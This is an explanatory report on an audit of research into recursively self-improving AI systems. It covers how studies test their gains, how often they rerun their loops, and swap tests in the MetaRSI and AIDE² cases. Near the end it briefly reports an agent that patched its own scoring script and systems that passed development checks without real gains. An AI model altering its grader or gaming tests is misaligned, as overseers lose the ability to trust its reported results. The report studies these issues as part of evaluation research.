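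An AI assistant read each paper and proposed codes for 30 items, such as what the loop changes and who grades the result. The coding rules set two standards for tests of the final system. A study meets the broad standard if it reports any test beyond the development tasks, even if the two are only partly separate or the paper doesn't explain how they were separated. It meets the strict standard only if the test tasks influenced none of the loop's choices. The counts include reported tests regardless of their results.

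### What the 90 studies report

| Test or control | Studies | Share of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Any test beyond the development tasks | 81 | 90% |
| Test tasks free of any selection | 54 | 60% |
| Outside scores across several rounds | 39 | 43% |
| Rival method with a matched budget | 33 | 37% |
| Two or more reruns of the loop, with outside scores | 20 | 22% |
| Null control | 17 | 19% |

The first two rows differ by 27 studies. In 14 of them, the test tasks also influenced a choice, such as which saved version to report. Another 5 held out only part of the data behind the main result, and 8 did not explain how the test tasks related to the loop.

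A rerun repeats the whole loop from the same starting point. Testing one finished system ten times doesn't count as a rerun, because it measures the noise in the test, not whether a second run would find an equally good system. Reruns take a lot of compute when each one trains a model or runs an agent thousands of times. Of the studies, 73% report a single run or don't give the number of runs.

A null control runs the loop without useful feedback, like the placebo runs described earlier. A study can show that its final system is better without a null control by testing it on fresh tasks, so the 19% figure does not mean that the other studies are wrong. The control matters most when a loop scores many candidates, or when researchers attribute the gain to a particular kind of feedback.

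Independent graders are hardest to find for open-ended work. In 25 studies, people or models had to judge the outputs at least in part. For the outside test, one of these studies used only human raters, four used only a model judge, and 15 used a mixture of graders. The other five had no outside test.

### The human-coded sample

A human coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the AI assistant's codes. The human and the assistant disagreed on 177 of 900 codes. A third reader settled each disagreement from the full text, without knowing which code came from the human, and sided with the human 174 times. The assistant therefore made at least 174 errors, about 19% of its codes in the sample.

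One study later proved ineligible. Of the remaining 29 studies, 22 describe their own system as recursively self-improving. In this group, 45% used test tasks free of any selection, compared with 60% in the full count, and 14% reported two or more reruns with outside scores, compared with 22% in the full count.

The 60% figure is probably too high, because most of it rests on AI codes that nobody checked individually. Of the 29 sampled studies, the assistant originally coded 66% as having selection-free test tasks, but the settled codes gave 41%. Chen and colleagues tightened the rules and recoded the other studies with the assistant's help, but 64% of those are still coded as having such tasks. The human-coded sample is too small to give a precise replacement, since 10 out of 22 is compatible with a true share from about 27% to 65%.

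The figure for reruns is more reliable. The human and the assistant agreed on that item for 97% of the studies, compared with 67% for selection-free tasks. Readers can usually see easily whether a paper reports several runs, but they may have to search an appendix to learn how its researchers chose the version they tested. The assistant undercounted null controls, finding them in 7% of the sampled studies, while the settled codes gave 28%, so the overall figure of 19% may be too low.

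### Evidence for different claims

A paper can claim that its final system is better, that gains build up over rounds, that the loop produces gains reliably, or that the system has become better at improving itself. Chen and colleagues match each claim to the evidence needed to support it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence that is not enough | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better final system | First and final versions tested on selection-free tasks by an independent grader | A higher development score | 54 of 90 |
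| Accumulating gains | Outside scores across successive rounds | One outside score at the end | 27 of 45 |
| Repeatable gains | Several full runs, each with outside scores | Repeated tests of one finished system | 20 of 90 |
| Better improver | Old and new improvers applied to the same system with equal budgets | A better final system | 4 of 26 |

The second and fourth rows cover only studies that make the claim. The first count is based on how researchers used the test tasks and does not show that the grader was independent.

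Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. Gains can accumulate over ten rounds in a single lucky run, and a loop can produce a better system in repeated runs while making all its progress in the first round. The first three claims can hold for a loop whose improver never changes, as in many useful systems, because only the fourth is specifically about recursion.

### The swap test

Larger gains in later rounds don't prove that the improver has become better, because the system it works on changes too, and some systems are easier to improve than others. Suppose any improver would raise system A's score by 0.1 and system B's by 0.8. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one will look eight times as good even though the two are equally capable. A swap test avoids this by giving both improvers identical copies of one system and the same budget, then testing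 the results.

MetaRSI shows that the opposite error is also possible. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with three parts. One writes training data from the model's own attempts, another edits the prompts and tools around the model, and a third trains the weights. A scheduler decides which to use next. After each "term", a full pass with a fixed budget, another agent revises the scheduling rules. The same 35-billion-weight model fills all these roles.

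In its first term, MetaRSI raised the model's average score on four programming, science and mathematics benchmarks by 10.9 points. In the second term, the updated improver added 7.2 points. When Tan and colleagues gave the original improver a copy of the same system and the same budget, it added only 4.9 points. The updated improver was therefore better by 2.3 points, and the second-term gain was smaller because there was less room left for improvement.

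This result is useful because the updated improver led on all four benchmarks and the scores are averages over five runs. But the margins were small, the largest being 3.3 points on AIME, which is at most two of its 60 problems.

The researchers continued both versions for five terms. The version with updates finished 5.5 points ahead, but its gain per term fell to 1.4 points, and the other version's fell to 0.7. There was no sign that improvement was accelerating. From the third term on, the two improvers were working on different systems, so the later results show the value of the updates over a whole run. Further swap tests would be needed to show that each new improver was better than the last.

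### AIDE² and an inconclusive swap test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on AIDE², a loop that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. An outer agent proposes a rewrite. The rewritten agent then works on a set of machine-learning and programming tasks with a fixed dollar budget, and the system keeps the rewrite if its average score on private data is the highest so far.

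During an eight-day run, the system accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The seven acceptances alone are weak evidence, since a loop of the same length would accept about four rewrites even if none were real improvements. Results on four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the run are stronger evidence. The final agent beat the original on all four, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. It also matched or beat an agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years.

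These results support a claim about the final agent but do not show recursive improvement, because Weco's human-engineered agent proposed every rewrite in the run and never changed. To test whether a rewritten agent would be better at improving agents, Srikanth and colleagues started six new 50-step runs from the best agent in the first half of the original run. That agent proposed the rewrites in three of the new runs, and the human-engineered agent proposed them in the other three.

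The average final scores were 0.780 for the rewritten agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The rewritten agent approached its final score after about 20 steps and the human-engineered one after about 40, but the researchers call the test inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. The scores also came from the tasks used for selection. More runs, each followed by outside tests, would have cost too much. Each additional run would take about four days at the pace of the original experiment.

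### Comparisons in the 26 studies

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report a related comparison, and 22 of those comparisons favour the proposed method. Only four of the 23 are swap tests with matched budgets. Another three start both improvers from the same system but do not state that the improvers had equal budgets.

Seven studies compare a run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed. This shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but the improvers in the two runs are soon working on different systems, as in MetaRSI's later terms. Nine studies make other comparisons, such as between an evaluator that adapts and one that doesn't, and three report no comparisons.

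Not all of the four matched swap tests gave a simple positive result. One tested STOP, a program that improves code and can rewrite itself. The rewritten version improved code better than the original with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or the open model Mixtral.

The high share of favourable comparisons is also less impressive than it looks, because researchers who find no advantage are less likely to claim one. AIDE² ran a matched swap test but is not among the 26 because it does not claim to have produced a better improver.

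### Development gains that did not fully carry over

In 24 of the 114 studies, Chen and colleagues found development gains that carried over to outside tests only partly or not at all. They divide them as follows:

- In 11 studies, the development signal and the outside test disagreed about the same systems.
- In 5, the outside gain was smaller or did not extend to a different kind of task.
- In 7, gains reversed in later rounds or did not recur in other runs.
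- In 1, the system altered part of its own test.

The first group includes the kitchen robot that kept passing its tests without completing its main task. It also includes R²Flow, where most changes that one version of the loop accepted raised the training reward but lowered the score on held-out tasks. In the third group, a system called DataFoundry performed best after two rounds, and a third round cut its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3.

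The altered test is from AIDE². One scoring script abandoned all test cases if a single one crashed, and the final agent patched it to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues call the patch a repair, which seems fair, but an agent that can repair its grader may also be able to weaken it.

The figure of 24 out of 114 loops, or 21%, is not a failure rate. Some of these systems made substantial outside gains that were smaller than their development gains, and in six cases the problem affected a rival method, an experimental variant or a rejected candidate. Many other studies could not have revealed a problem, because 64 of the 90 main studies did not report development and outside scores in a way that allowed a comparison. Of the 26 that did, 22 (85%) showed some divergence, but researchers may be more likely to publish both scores when the difference is interesting, so this is not a failure rate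 either.

### Limits of the audit

The search found only papers that use a particular phrase, and many studies of self-generated training data don't use it. The sample also includes loops that revise prompts or software without training a model. The percentages therefore describe the literature on recursive self-improvement and may not hold for self-play or preference training in general.

As a partial check, Chen and colleagues also coded 20 well-known works that Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*. Only two of these had appeared in the search. Nine of the 20 (45%) used selection-free test tasks, and five (25%) reported reruns with outside scores. The set includes *Absolute Zero*, Voyager and *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, all of which Chen and colleagues coded as having no such reruns. The pattern is similar to that in the search sample,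 but Wu, Xu and colleagues chose these works as examples, so they are not a representative sample either.

Most of the papers were also very new, with 106 of the 173 records appearing since the start of September 2026. Among the 90 main studies, 66% of those posted since then used selection-free tasks, compared with 46% of earlier ones. This 19-point difference could reflect better practice, but its uncertainty range runs from a 3-point decline to a 40-point increase.

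The codes leave out any tests that researchers ran but did not report, and no second person checked which papers qualified. A study with two reruns counts the same as one with twenty. The codes record what kind of grader a study used, but not whether that grader made the same mistakes as the training judge.

### Comparison with the 2026 surveys

Surveys from the same year reach similar conclusions but do not measure how often studies run each test. Wu and colleagues conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates. *AI4AI Survey* (2026), which draws on hundreds of studies, finds only limited evidence of lasting, compounding improvement, according to the audit's summary.

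Chen, Wang and Qu found that nearly all the papers they surveyed concern improvement against a fixed outside standard, with people still checking the results. They classified most papers by keywords in titles and abstracts, which can show a paper's topic but seldom how its researchers chose their test tasks. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the audit's distinction between a better agent and a better ability to produce further improvements, and call for rigorous tests of the second.

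The surveys and the audit cover many of the same systems, and the audit took much of its standard of evidence from Wu and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The audit's own contribution is its counts. Its finding that reruns and matched swap tests are rare is better supported than its estimate of how many studies keep their test tasks free of selection. A human coder and the AI assistant largely agreed on the reruns, and a separate blind coder reviewed the improver comparisons.
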